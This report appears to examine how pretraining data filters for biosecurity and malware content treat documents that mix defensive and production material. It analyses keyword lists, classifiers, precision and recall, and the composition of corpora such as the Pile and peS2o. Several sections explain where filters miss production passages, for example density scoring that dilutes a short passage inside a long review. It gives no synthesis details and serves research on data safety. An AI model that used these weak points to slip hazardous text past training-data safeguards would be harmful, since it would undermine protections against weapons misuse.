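# Documents that mix treatment or detection content with synthesis content, and how pretraining filters handle them

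## What is a mixed document, and why is it hard to filter?

A mixed document contains some material that helps people treat, detect, prevent or respond to a dangerous agent or an attack, and other material that helps someone make, modify or deploy it. For example, a clinical review of a toxin may describe the antidote and also explain where the toxin comes from and how people have produced it. A report on a piece of malware may list the signs of infection and also explain how the code works. Some developers of large language models delete hazardous material from their training data, and mixed documents are difficult for them because they have to decide what to do with a text that is only partly hazardous.

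### Pretraining and the case for filtering it

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that usually includes web pages, scientific papers, reference works and code. Current corpora contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the model reads them, it adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to gradually get better at predicting the next token. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models gain most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

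That second point is the main argument for filtering early. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Developers can also try "unlearning", which means altering a finished model to remove a body of knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, that unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content without impairing other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further on text they choose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier safeguards for such models consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer of this further training. If the model was never trained on the hazardous text, an attacker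 has to teach it the subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already has.

Several developers already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes removing hazardous biosecurity text with filters first built for GPT-4o. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, also filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, whose data leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Concern about misuse has grown, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that multiple developers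 can no longer use their own test results to rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Outsiders know little about how the companies' filters work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what frontier developers had published and found no precise account of what anyone had removed, how they had removed it, or how much.

### Defensive, production and target content

A mixed document contains both defensive content and production content. Defensive content helps people treat, detect, prevent or respond to an agent or an attack. Production content helps someone make, modify or deploy one.

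A filter's target content is what it looks for, and this is often much broader than production content. Researchers usually test filters on a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, partly because the small models they can afford to train would not show a dangerous ability even without filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving biology, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, adopted the same target. In those experiments, the filter should delete treatment guidelines. O'Brien and colleagues targeted the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless substitute for bioweapons knowledge.

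Researchers call the material a model should not learn the forget set, and the material it should still learn the retain set. Collateral removal is the loss of text that the filter should have kept. These terms are easy to apply when each document belongs entirely to one set. A mixed document contains material from both, so a developer who filters whole documents must either keep text the model should not learn or remove text it should.

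### The unit of decision

Every filter applies to some unit of text, and the crudest unit is the whole document. Chen and colleagues gave each document a harmfulness score and dropped those that scored too high. Some filters score smaller passages but still act on the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) that was limited to 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks, scored each chunk, and flagged the entire document if any chunk scored above the limit. A blocklist, a list of terms whose presence gets a document removed or sent for closer review, also usually acts on the whole document.

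Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so their filter could stop a model from learning a few words on a page while leaving the rest alone. Filtering this precisely is difficult because the meaning of a word is seldom clear in isolation. "Virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, depending on the surrounding text. Their classifier therefore uses the context on both sides of each token. They also wanted it to catch whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", all three words should count as medical, because a filter that caught only "catheter" would leave the rest of the instruction in place.

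### Three arrangements

How much a smaller unit helps depends on how the document arranges its two kinds of content.

Some mixed documents keep treatment or detection content and synthesis content in separate sections. A review might spend six sections on symptoms, diagnosis and care, and one on production. Because headings mark where the production section starts and ends, a human editor could remove it and leave an article that still makes sense. Software can do the same if it filters parts of a document rather than whole documents, and if the headings survive the conversion from web page or PDF to plain text.

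Other documents interleave the two, switching between laboratory work and patients from one paragraph, or even one sentence, to the next. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) took 5,000 papers from the forget set that accompanies WMDP-Bio and scored every sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. They wanted to mark the hazardous sentences and keep them, but a filter that deleted sentences would also have to choose a threshold. The share of sentences they marked rose from 25% with a strict threshold to 40.5% with a middling one and 86% with a loose one. In one passage they print, the marked sentence sits between unmarked clinical sentences and explains which immune cells keep a common virus under control, which most doctors would call ordinary immunology. Lee and colleagues say their score is a heuristic built from keywords.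 A better score would make fewer such mistakes, but any method that divides interleaved text has to make hundreds of close calls per document and will get some of them wrong.

Mixed documents are hardest to filter when a single sentence or fact serves both purposes. Suppose a security notice states which input field of a program fails to check the length of what a user types. An administrator can use that sentence to patch the program, and an attacker can use it to attack the program. Biology has the same problem. Lee and colleagues point out that facts which make vaccine development possible also lower the barrier to creating a biological threat. A filter cannot remove the harmful use of such a fact and keep the beneficial one, and making the wording vaguer makes it less useful for both. The remaining question is whether the fact does more good in the model than harm, which cannot be settled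 from the text alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that whether a piece of data counts as harmful depends on context.

The people who build filters mostly don't try to solve this last problem. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a filter can isolate harmful information when general scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear for some dual-use abilities, and they avoid the question by using WMDP-Bio to define their target. Rathi and Radford concede that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly, but they still think filtering is the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. Casper and colleagues list the effectiveness of filtering among the unsolved problems for computer security, where attack and defence require much the same skills.

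### One review, several outcomes

An invented example shows why the choice of unit matters. A 10,000-word review of a fictional plant toxin covers history, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment in 9,300 words, and production in one continuous passage of 700 words.

A filter that classifies whole documents must either delete the entire review or keep it. Deleting it also removes the 9,300 other words, about thirteen for every word of production content. Keeping it puts all 700 production words into the corpus. Models can learn from small amounts of text scattered through their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional snippets in English pages. A policy of keeping every such review might therefore matter, even though a single review, with 700 production words among trillions, would hardly matter.

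If the filter instead scores chunks of 2,000 words and deletes only those that score too high, the review is split into five chunks. The amount of other content lost with the production passage then depends on where the software splits the file. If the passage falls inside one chunk, the filter removes 2,000 words, of which 1,300 are not production content. If the passage straddles a boundary and both chunks score too high, the filter removes 4,000 words, of which 3,300 are not production content.

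The best outcome is to cut only the passage itself, which requires finding where it starts and ends. If the filter starts cutting 150 words too late and stops 100 words too late, it leaves 150 words of production content in the review and removes 100 words of something else, perhaps the opening of the section on treatment. Even with these errors, the result is still far better than losing 9,300 words.

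A filter has more boundaries to find when synthesis content is interleaved with treatment or detection content. A single 700-word block of synthesis content has two boundaries, but the same words split into ten 70-word passages have twenty. If the filter misses each boundary by ten words, it misclassifies 200 words instead of 20. If 300 of the 700 words also tell a doctor what to test for, they belong to both categories, so the document can't be divided into separate word counts for each.

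### Precision, recall and the threshold

A classifier gives each unit of text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the filter removes text that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Precision is the share of flagged text that is target content. Recall is the share of all target content that the filter flags. A false positive is harmless text that the filter flags, and a false negative is target content that it misses.

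The table shows invented counts for 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain target content, under a low and a high threshold.

| Threshold | Target, flagged | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Target, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 90 | 60 | 10 | 840 | 90 of 150 = 60% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| High (0.8) | 63 | 7 | 37 | 893 | 63 of 70 = 90% | 63 of 100 = 63% |

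Lowering the threshold removes 27 more of the documents the developer wants gone, but also 53 more harmless ones. Glarou and Jaggi describe the same tension in their set-up. The data their filter keeps still includes some text that teaches the unwanted subject, along with text that teaches useful ones, and stricter filtering removes more of both. Which error to prefer is a matter of judgment. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered because they worried more about missing hazardous documents than about losing harmless ones.

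Even a small error rate can also remove many harmless documents from a corpus as large as those used in practice. The main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used has about 410 million documents. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless document in a hundred, it would discard roughly four million.

These measures can give very different results for a mixed document depending on whether they count documents or words. When a filter flags the toxin review, a count of documents records a true positive, because the review does contain production content. Counted by word, the same decision has a recall of 100% but a precision of 7%, since only 700 of the 10,000 deleted words were production content. The clumsy cut described above, which removed 550 production words and 100 others, has a precision of about 85% and a recall of about 79%. Rathi and Radford argue for filtering by token because a filter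 that judges whole documents must give up word-level precision to reach the same recall. A developer could thus report perfect document-level precision and still have deleted a great deal of defensive text from correctly flagged documents.

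## Why do reviews, textbooks, patents and threat reports include production content?

Most people who write mixed documents include production content because the conventions of their genre or, for patents, the law call for it, not because they want to teach anyone to make a weapon. Those conventions also largely determine where the production content appears, and so how easily a filter could separate it from the rest.

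### Reviews

A review article summarises what other researchers have published on a subject. Many of its readers come from other specialities, so the authors usually try to cover the whole subject. A review of a toxin might cover its origin and chemistry, then how it harms the body, then detection and treatment. Production content tends to come early, in the sections on history, sources or chemistry. Some of it is there for completeness, but later sections may also depend on it. A toxin's chemical form affects how long it persists and which tests will find it, and impurities from manufacture can help investigators trace a sample.

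A review usually covers production in a few sentences that summarize other people's work and cite the original papers for the details. Headings typically separate these sentences from the clinical sections. However, a systematic review of whether one drug works may not mention production at all, and a review of laboratory research on a virus may mix discussion of experiments and patients throughout.

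### Textbooks

Medical textbooks often give each disease or poison its own chapter, with the same sections on cause, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. Any production content usually falls under the cause or the history. Military medical textbooks tend to have more of it, because doctors preparing for casualties need to know which agents an enemy might use and how people would be exposed to them. Their chapters may therefore cover past weapons programmes before treatment. Production and treatment content are again in separate sections, but the pattern repeats from chapter to chapter, so one book can contain many short production passages far apart.

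Laboratory textbooks are harder to divide into diagnostic and production content because the same sentence often covers both. Hospital laboratories identify many bacteria by growing them from a patient's sample, so a student who learns to diagnose an infection also learns to culture the organism.

How corpus builders divide textbooks also matters, because the same textbook can be a single mixed document in one corpus and a set of mostly unmixed ones in another. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB training corpus that includes a large collection of whole books, averaging 538 KiB, or roughly 137,000 tokens, each. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used would have to process a book of that length in about 17 chunks, and one high-scoring chunk would be enough to remove the whole book. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes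 a newer corpus of openly licensed text. One of its sources is a website with just over 3,000 textbooks, which Kandpal and colleagues extracted section by section, producing 62,269 documents, or about 20 per book. A filter that deletes whole documents would remove one section of such a book and leave the others.

### Patents

Patents are the only one of these genres that must by law include instructions. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, and in return the inventor must tell the public how it works. US law requires a description clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The European Patent Convention has a similar rule, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires member countries to have one.

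A patent is invalid if it doesn't enable a skilled reader to make and use the invention. American courts accept that the reader may need some trial and error, but not "undue experimentation". In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a patent that claimed an entire class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies but gave the sequences of only 26. The Court ruled unanimously that the patent did not give readers enough information to make the whole class, and said that inventors who claim more must enable more. Applicants who want broad protection therefore have a reason to include many worked examples.

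However, the rule covers the invention, which may be entirely defensive, so a patent on a treatment or test may contain no production content for the agent. The inventor of an antidote has to explain how to make the antidote, but not necessarily the poison. Production content for the poison is more likely when it is an ingredient or a starting point, as in a vaccine made from a disabled toxin. Even then, applicants may leave out what people in the field already know. If words cannot adequately describe a microorganism, they can deposit a sample in a recognised collection. Governments can also intervene. The United States, for example, can order an application kept secret if publishing it would harm national security.

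When a patent contains such content, its layout helps to locate it. Kandpal and colleagues note that patents follow a highly standardised format, with required sections for the background, the detailed description and the claims. The background explains the problem the invention is meant to solve, the detailed description contains the instructions, often as worked examples, and the claims set the legal limits. Software could easily remove the whole detailed description, but that would also remove the instructions for making and using the antidote. Separating production content from treatment content within the description is harder, because one example may cover how the inventors prepared a material and the next how they tested a treatment against it.

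### Threat reports

Security companies and government agencies publish threat reports after they investigate an attack or a piece of malware. A typical report opens with a summary, explains how the attackers got in and what their software did, and closes with advice for defenders. The closing part often includes "indicators of compromise", such as the digital fingerprints of malicious files and the network addresses the attackers used, and may include detection rules that security software can run to search for the same malware elsewhere.

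Defenders need the explanation as well as the indicators because indicators go out of date quickly. An attacker can switch to a new network address in minutes, but needs longer to change how the malware behaves. Someone who understands the behaviour can write a rule that also catches the next version. The explanation also lets other analysts check the findings. Authors tend to describe malware or print short extracts instead of publishing a complete working copy, though, and researchers who discover a new flaw commonly wait for a fix before giving details.

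The indicators and rules are easy to separate out, since they usually form lists at the end. The explanation is much harder to divide because much of it is useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, if a report states that the malware disguises itself as an ordinary system program, a defender learns what to look for and an attacker learns a way to hide.

Routine cleaning that has nothing to do with safety can also remove the defensive part of a mixed document, such as a threat report, and leave the rest. Neither the Pile nor the Common Pile has a dedicated source of security reports, so these mostly have to come from web pages. Corpus builders apply simple rules to such pages to remove menus, code and other clutter. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus whose builders removed web paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, counting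 any line of text as a paragraph. Under that rule, a list of file fingerprints with one on each line would disappear, while the prose account of the attack would stay.

The Common Pile's filtering rules would have similar effects. To protect privacy, Kandpal and colleagues replaced network addresses in web pages with a placeholder, which makes a list of malicious addresses useless. They also discarded web pages that contained curly braces, a common sign of computer code. Rules in YARA, a widely used format for detecting malware, need curly braces, so the filter would discard an entire report if it printed one. These effects are inferred from the filtering rules, and neither team reports how many security pages were changed.

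### Papers on detection methods

Researchers who develop a test for a toxin or pathogen have to show that it works. They usually run it on samples with known amounts of the target and on samples with none, then report the smallest amount the test can detect and how often it is wrong. This requires some of the target material or a safe substitute. Many teams buy it, get it from a reference laboratory or use an inactivated form, and their papers may only name the supplier. Others prepare it themselves and explain how.

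These documents include production details because other scientists should be able to repeat the work. Under STARD, a checklist that many medical journals use for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should describe the test in enough detail for others to replicate it. If the result depends on how the samples were prepared, readers may need those details too, although journals have occasionally withheld such passages. Much the same applies to research on malware detection, where a team that wants to test a detector against new attacks may have to create some.

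Detection papers usually describe the preparation under "Materials and methods" or in a supplementary file. A filter could find the methods section by its heading, but that section also explains how to run the test, often in the same paragraph or the next one. Detection papers resemble patents in this respect. The abstract, introduction and discussion seldom contain production content, while the methods section contains both production content and the most useful defensive detail.

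### What corpora take from patents and papers

A filter only processes the parts of a document that the corpus builder collected. Several well-known corpora leave out the most detailed parts of many patents and papers, usually because of access, licensing or text quality.

Patents show the contrast most clearly. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues took only the background section of each US patent, because they wanted technical writing for a non-technical audience. They describe a typical background as an introduction to the field and the problem. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, count 5,883,037 of these sections, from patents granted between 1976 and September 2020. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues kept whole patents and published applications, about 17 million of them after cleaning. The average patent document in the Common Pile is about 39 kilobytes,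 and the average background section in the Pile is about 4. The two collections cover different patents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Pile omits around nine-tenths of a typical patent. The omitted text includes the detailed description, where both the production content and the instructions for using a treatment or test would be.

Gao and colleagues took complete biomedical papers for the Pile from PubMed Central, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. For publications that were not in the archive, they took titles and abstracts from PubMed, a much larger index. Whether the Pile contains a paper's methods section therefore depends mainly on whether the paper was free to read.

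The peS2o dataset, a collection of academic papers prepared for training language models, has a similar mixture. Soldaini and Lo (2023) report in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* that its second version holds 8.2 million full papers and 30.6 million records with only a title and an abstract. Dolma's table of sources lists 38.8 million "papers", which matches the sum of those two figures, so about four in five of them are probably abstracts. Kandpal and colleagues took only full papers with an open licence from a later version of peS2o. Semantic Scholar, the search engine behind the dataset, classes about 39% of these papers as medicine and 24% as biology, with some papers in both groups.

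The table gives the size of each collection. The token counts for the Pile are estimated from its file sizes, and those for the Common Pile include repeated passes over the same text during training.

| Corpus | Patents | Full papers | Titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Background sections only: 5.9 million, about 5.2 billion tokens | PubMed Central: 3.1 million, about 30 billion tokens | PubMed: 15.5 million, about 4.5 billion tokens |
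| peS2o, version 2 | None | 8.2 million, 36.1 billion words | 30.6 million, 5.9 billion words |
| The Common Pile, after cleaning | Whole patents: 17.0 million, 41.3 billion tokens | PubMed Central: 3.8 million, 36.8 billion tokens; peS2o: 6.1 million, 273.9 billion tokens | No biomedical abstracts as a separate source |

Abstracts outnumber full papers in the Pile and in peS2o, but full papers supply much more of the text. In peS2o, full papers make up 21% of the documents but 86% of the words. Training on either corpus therefore exposes a model to many methods sections, even though most of the publications appear only as abstracts.

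Developers also decide how many times to train a model on each source. Kandpal and colleagues tested their sources by training small models on them, then gave more weight to the sources that produced better results. In their main training run of one trillion tokens, they used the peS2o papers six times, the PubMed Central papers once, and only a quarter of the patent text. A production passage in a peS2o paper would appear six times in training, while one in a patent would probably not appear at all. Safety played no part in setting these weights. The corpus's "toxicity" filter targets abusive language, and the team did not apply it to patents, PubMed Central or peS2o.

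How corpus builders convert papers to plain text affects what a later filter can do. Soldaini and Lo kept section headings and paragraphs, so software could still find a methods section and remove it. They dropped figures, tables and reference lists. Medical authors often put doses and test results in tables, so this step removes some defensive content before any safety filter runs. Soldaini and Lo also deleted individual sections whose words were so improbable that the text was likely to be garbled. Removing one section and keeping the rest is therefore already an ordinary step in preparing a corpus, at least when the text quality is poor.

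These choices also affect how to read experiments on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models mainly on web pages, then added 31.1 million documents from peS2o in a shorter final stage. Those documents average about 368 tokens, which suggests that most are abstracts, and the two removed peS2o documents printed as examples each consist of a title and an abstract. The results for this source are therefore better evidence of how a filter treats short summaries than of how it treats full papers with methods sections. Full papers can still enter a corpus through a web crawl. When O'Brien and colleagues examined a sample of the web pages that their filter had removed, they found that scientific papers were a common source of the targeted knowledge.

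### How common are mixed documents?

None of these studies measured how often a review, textbook, patent or threat report contains both defensive and production content. The teams that built the corpora counted documents, bytes and tokens by source. O'Brien and colleagues counted the documents their filters removed, but did not record how many were mixed. Descriptions of each genre's typical layout are therefore generalisations from how people usually write, and the share of documents that differ is unknown.

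The available evidence is indirect. Rathi and Radford cite earlier data-cleaning research which found that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, but they give no rate in that discussion. Lee and colleagues' keyword-based scores suggest that biomedical papers often use laboratory and clinical language side by side, but a sentence can use laboratory vocabulary without helping anyone produce anything dangerous.

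## What does a keyword list do to a mixed document?

A keyword list flags a mixed document when enough listed terms appear anywhere in it. The software only compares strings of letters, so a toxin's name counts the same in a paragraph about the antidote as in one about production. Developers still use lists because they run quickly on ordinary processors, whereas a classifier usually runs on the expensive chips used to train models.

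A crude list can remove a lot of useful text. The builders of C4, a web corpus, left out every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive searches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web pages at all. Later teams have kept using them but chosen the terms more carefully.

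### How O'Brien and colleagues made their list

O'Brien and colleagues started with 15,231 papers from the forget set that accompanies WMDP-Bio. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract each paper's specialised biology terms, such as the names of organisms, diseases, compounds and laboratory methods. They instructed the model to leave out everyday words and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus".

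O'Brien and colleagues then showed the same model each term on its own, without the paper, and asked whether the term was relevant to biological risk. The model compared each term with a set of categories, which they have not published. They kept any term that matched at least one category.

The last, statistical check kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers rather than general biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues chose 40% after trying several cut-offs on a separate set of documents. General papers outnumbered target papers by roughly four to one, so a term equally common in both would have only about a fifth of its occurrences in target papers. To pass, a term had to be roughly two and a half times as common in target papers as in general ones. Even so, up to 60% of a passing term's occurrences could be in papers that nobody wanted to remove.

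The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter deletes a flagged document immediately, while the milder version sends it to a classifier, which decides whether to delete it. O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier for only one of their two main filtered models, and only in the final stage of training. For the first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, two listed terms were enough for the filter to delete a document.

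The paper words this rule in two ways. It describes a search for "two or more" terms, but in the next sentence the filter takes no action on documents without "more than two", which would make the minimum three. Both wordings remain in the version that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In a blog post about the work, they write "two or more" throughout, so the real minimum is probably two.

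### Defensive terms on the list

O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms. Most are names of viruses, parts of the immune system, or laboratory methods and materials, which could appear in either defensive or production content. At least seven are more clearly defensive:

- "inactivated vaccine"
- "virological surveillance"
- "clinical and serological follow-up"
- "immunosuppressive therapies"
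- "antimicrobial surfaces"
- "elvitegravir", a drug for HIV
- "moving epidemic method", a way of using past seasons to judge when a flu epidemic has started

If the sample is typical, the full list has more than 400 such terms, but a sample of 100 is small, so the true number could be half or twice that. A public-health report that mentioned an inactivated vaccine and virological surveillance would meet the two-term rule without containing any production content.

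These terms got through because every step selected terms by subject, regardless of purpose. The model extracted terms from whole papers, and a paper about how a virus changes may well discuss vaccines in its introduction. The second step filtered for relevance to biological risk, and vaccines are clearly relevant to it.

The statistical check might have caught some of these terms, but the comparison papers made that less likely. The people who built WMDP-Bio had used keywords to keep papers on its biosecurity topics out of the general biology collection, so many ordinary papers on vaccines and outbreaks were probably missing from the comparison. Suppose a vaccine term appeared in 300 target papers and 400 general ones. Target papers would supply 43% of its occurrences, and it would pass. If the general collection had included another 500 vaccine papers that used the term, the share would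 fall to 25% and the term would fail.

A larger comparison collection would remove some defensive terms from the keyword list, but it would still sort terms by subject. To find terms that signal production, a developer would need to compare production passages with treatment passages on the same agents. The forget set doesn't allow this comparison because its labels apply to whole papers.

### Precision and recall

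O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents. The first contained papers they had held back when building the list, and versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. Most of the non-target documents were general biology papers, with some texts on other subjects such as law and physics. The list had a precision of 58.28% and a recall of 98.02%. The second set added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. Precision fell to 44.02% and recall was 98.21%.

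The list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the second set, a figure calculated here from the reported results. The set had 10,809 target documents and 19,521 harmless ones. At 98.21% recall, the list flagged about 10,620 target documents. Those made up 44.02% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,100 documents in all, including about 13,500 harmless ones.

The same arithmetic for the first set gives the counts in the table. The paper states only the group sizes, the precision and the recall.

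| Documents | Target documents flagged | Non-target documents flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: papers and rewritten papers | about 9,590 of 9,782 | about 6,860 of 12,884 (53%) | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| Web pages added to make the second set | all 1,027 | all 6,637 | 13% | 100% |
| Second set: everything | about 10,620 of 10,809 | about 13,500 of 19,521 (69%) | 44.02% | 98.21% |

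The 69% false positive rate does not apply to the web as a whole. Roughly two-thirds of the non-target documents were in the first set, and most of those were biology papers, which share much of their vocabulary with the target papers. The rest were web pages that O'Brien and colleagues had picked from pages the list had already flagged, so every harmless one was bound to count as a false positive. In the main web corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of all documents, so it cannot have flagged close to 69% of the harmless ones.

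The first set's result is more informative about scientific writing. In that set, 53% of the non-target documents contained at least two listed terms, even though WMDP-Bio's builders had already screened the general biology papers for biosecurity keywords.

The choice of web pages also affects the recall figure. The test included only web pages that the list had flagged, so the list could not miss any of the 1,027 target pages. The 98% recall is therefore good evidence about papers like those in the forget set, but it doesn't show how much target content on the web the list misses. The rewritten papers don't show this either, because O'Brien and colleagues told the model to keep all the technical terminology when it turned the papers into articles and lectures. A plainer explanation of the same material might contain few listed terms.

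Precision on web pages is probably much lower than in either test. Llama classified only 8,538 of about 75,000 flagged web pages (11%) as containing target content, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. Target content made up more than a third of the second test set but is rare on the web, so false positives outnumber true ones there even if the list leaves most harmless pages unflagged. Some of the matches are hard to explain. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the final training stage include a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. Both must have matched the list, because only matching documents were sent to the classifier.

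O'Brien and colleagues' preference for over-filtering also appears in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes a keyword list for texts in which AI systems turn against people. The goal was to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list, which includes terms such as "Superintelligence", also caught documents about software, biology and government.

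Preferring false positives to false negatives makes most sense when a classifier checks the flagged documents. A false positive then only uses some computing time, unless the classifier repeats the mistake, while a false negative stays in the training data because unflagged documents get no further check. If the filter uses the list alone, each false positive wrongly removes a document.

Because the labels in both tests apply to whole documents, neither test measures how much defensive text disappears with a flagged target paper.

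### Why long documents are more likely to match

A filter that flags any document with at least two listed terms is far more likely to flag long documents than short ones. Suppose, for illustration, that listed terms appear in harmless text independently of each other, at an average rate of one per 5,000 words. A 500-word news item would contain 0.1 listed terms on average, and a 10,000-word review would contain 2. If the average number is *x*, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of at least two terms as 1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x*). That is about 0.5% for the news item and 59% for the review, so the review is more than 120 times as likely to be flagged, though it is only 20 times as long.

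The table also shows the chances if the minimum were three, the other reading of the rule.

| Length in words | Average number of listed terms | Chance of two or more | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (news item) | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 (long article) | 0.4 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (textbook section) | 1 | 26% | 8% |
| 10,000 (review) | 2 | 59% | 32% |
| 100,000 (whole textbook) | 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

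Requiring three terms would spare many reviews, but it would make little difference to a whole textbook. Splitting the book into 5,000-word sections would help more, because at this rate the filter would delete about a quarter of them.

In real documents, listed terms cluster rather than appear independently, because an author who mentions one virus is likely to mention another. This weakens the effect of length. If listed terms always came in pairs, with one pair per 10,000 words, the average rate would be the same, but the news item would have a 5% chance of being flagged and the review a 63% chance. The review would then be about 13 times as likely to be flagged, rather than 120 times. The figures depend on the assumptions, but any rule that counts terms without adjusting for length will be more likely to flag a long document than a short one with the same mix of content.

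The toxin review described earlier could be deleted even without its 700 words on production. If listed terms appeared throughout at one per 5,000 words, cutting that passage would lower the chance of a flag only from 59% to 55%. A real medical review would probably use listed terms much more often. At one per 500 words, the other 9,300 words would contain about 19, so the filter would almost certainly delete the review with or without the production passage. A short page entirely about production would pass if it contained only one listed term.

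### Scoring by density

A filter can adjust for length by dividing the number of matches by the number of words. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compiled a list of names that are associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and call for extra caution, then scored each document by the density of those names. This method used the least compute of those they tested. They have not published the list or a threshold for it, so the figures below are invented.

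Density scoring removes the penalty for length, but it can miss a short production passage in a long document. Suppose the list contains only names specific to production, and the 700-word passage in the toxin review uses them 14 times. The passage alone would have a density of 20 per 1,000 words, but the full review would have a density of 1.4 because its other 9,300 words contain no matches. A filter with a threshold of 5 per 1,000 would delete the passage if it were a separate page, but would keep it as part of the review. In a 100,000-word textbook, the same passage would bring the density to only 0.14.

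Lowering the threshold to 1.4 listed names per 1,000 words would catch the review. But the rule would then be harsher on short documents than on long ones, because a single listed name would be enough to delete any document of 700 words or fewer.

The result also depends on which names are on the list. If the list includes the toxin, a clinical review that names it once every 100 words has a density of at least 10 per 1,000, and the filter deletes the review even if it contains no production content. The filter also deletes a 500-word public warning that names the toxin three times, because its density is 6. A long survey of many poisons that explains how to produce one of them could score below 5 and be kept. Density here measures how much of a document is about the toxin, which is a poor guide to whether the document explains how to make it.

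Documents with a little target content appear to be common, at least when the target is broad. Rathi and Radford used their token classifier to measure how much of each document in a corpus was medical. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than 10% medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some medical text but at most 10%. The share with a little weapons-production content is likely to be far smaller, because medicine is a much broader subject and a few stray medical words are enough to put a document in the middle group.

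Chen and colleagues left their keyword-density method out when they compared classifiers for accuracy, because they had designed it to catch only a specific subset of harmful text. They also tried combining it with a trained classifier, so that either could flag a document. Adding the keyword list did not consistently improve the balance between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. They suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the text that the list would find.

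A developer could also count terms within short stretches of text, for example by flagging a document only if two listed terms appear in the same 500-word stretch. A harmless 10,000-word review in which listed terms appear independently, on average once per 5,000 words, would then have about a 9% chance of being flagged, compared with 59% under the original rule. The production passage in the toxin review would still trigger the filter, because its 14 matches are close together. So would a paragraph on treatment that named a vaccine and a surveillance method, if both were on the list.

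## How does a classifier judge a document that is only partly hazardous?

A classifier usually gives a mixed document a single verdict. Several design choices in the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built make deletion more likely. They trained the classifier on labels that cover whole papers, the filter removes a document if even one chunk scores high, and any score above about 1% counts as high.

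### Labels for whole papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier mainly on the two collections of biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, a forget set (24,453 papers) and a general set (66,360 papers). Each label applies to a whole paper. The forget set includes papers that WMDP's builders used to write their test questions, so a paper might be there because of one fact in its methods section. The classifier then also learns to flag the paper's introduction, vaccine results and advice to health agencies.

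The damage depends on whether similar paragraphs also appear under the other label. The classifier learns that a passage about monitoring patients for fever is weak evidence for either label if such passages are as common in general papers as in target papers, but it learns to treat defensive discussion of a pathogen as evidence of hazardous content if that discussion appears almost only in target papers. The shortage of biosecurity papers in the general set, which also affected the keyword list, probably makes this error more likely for the agents that matter most. O'Brien and colleagues report no test of the classifier on defensive paragraphs alone.

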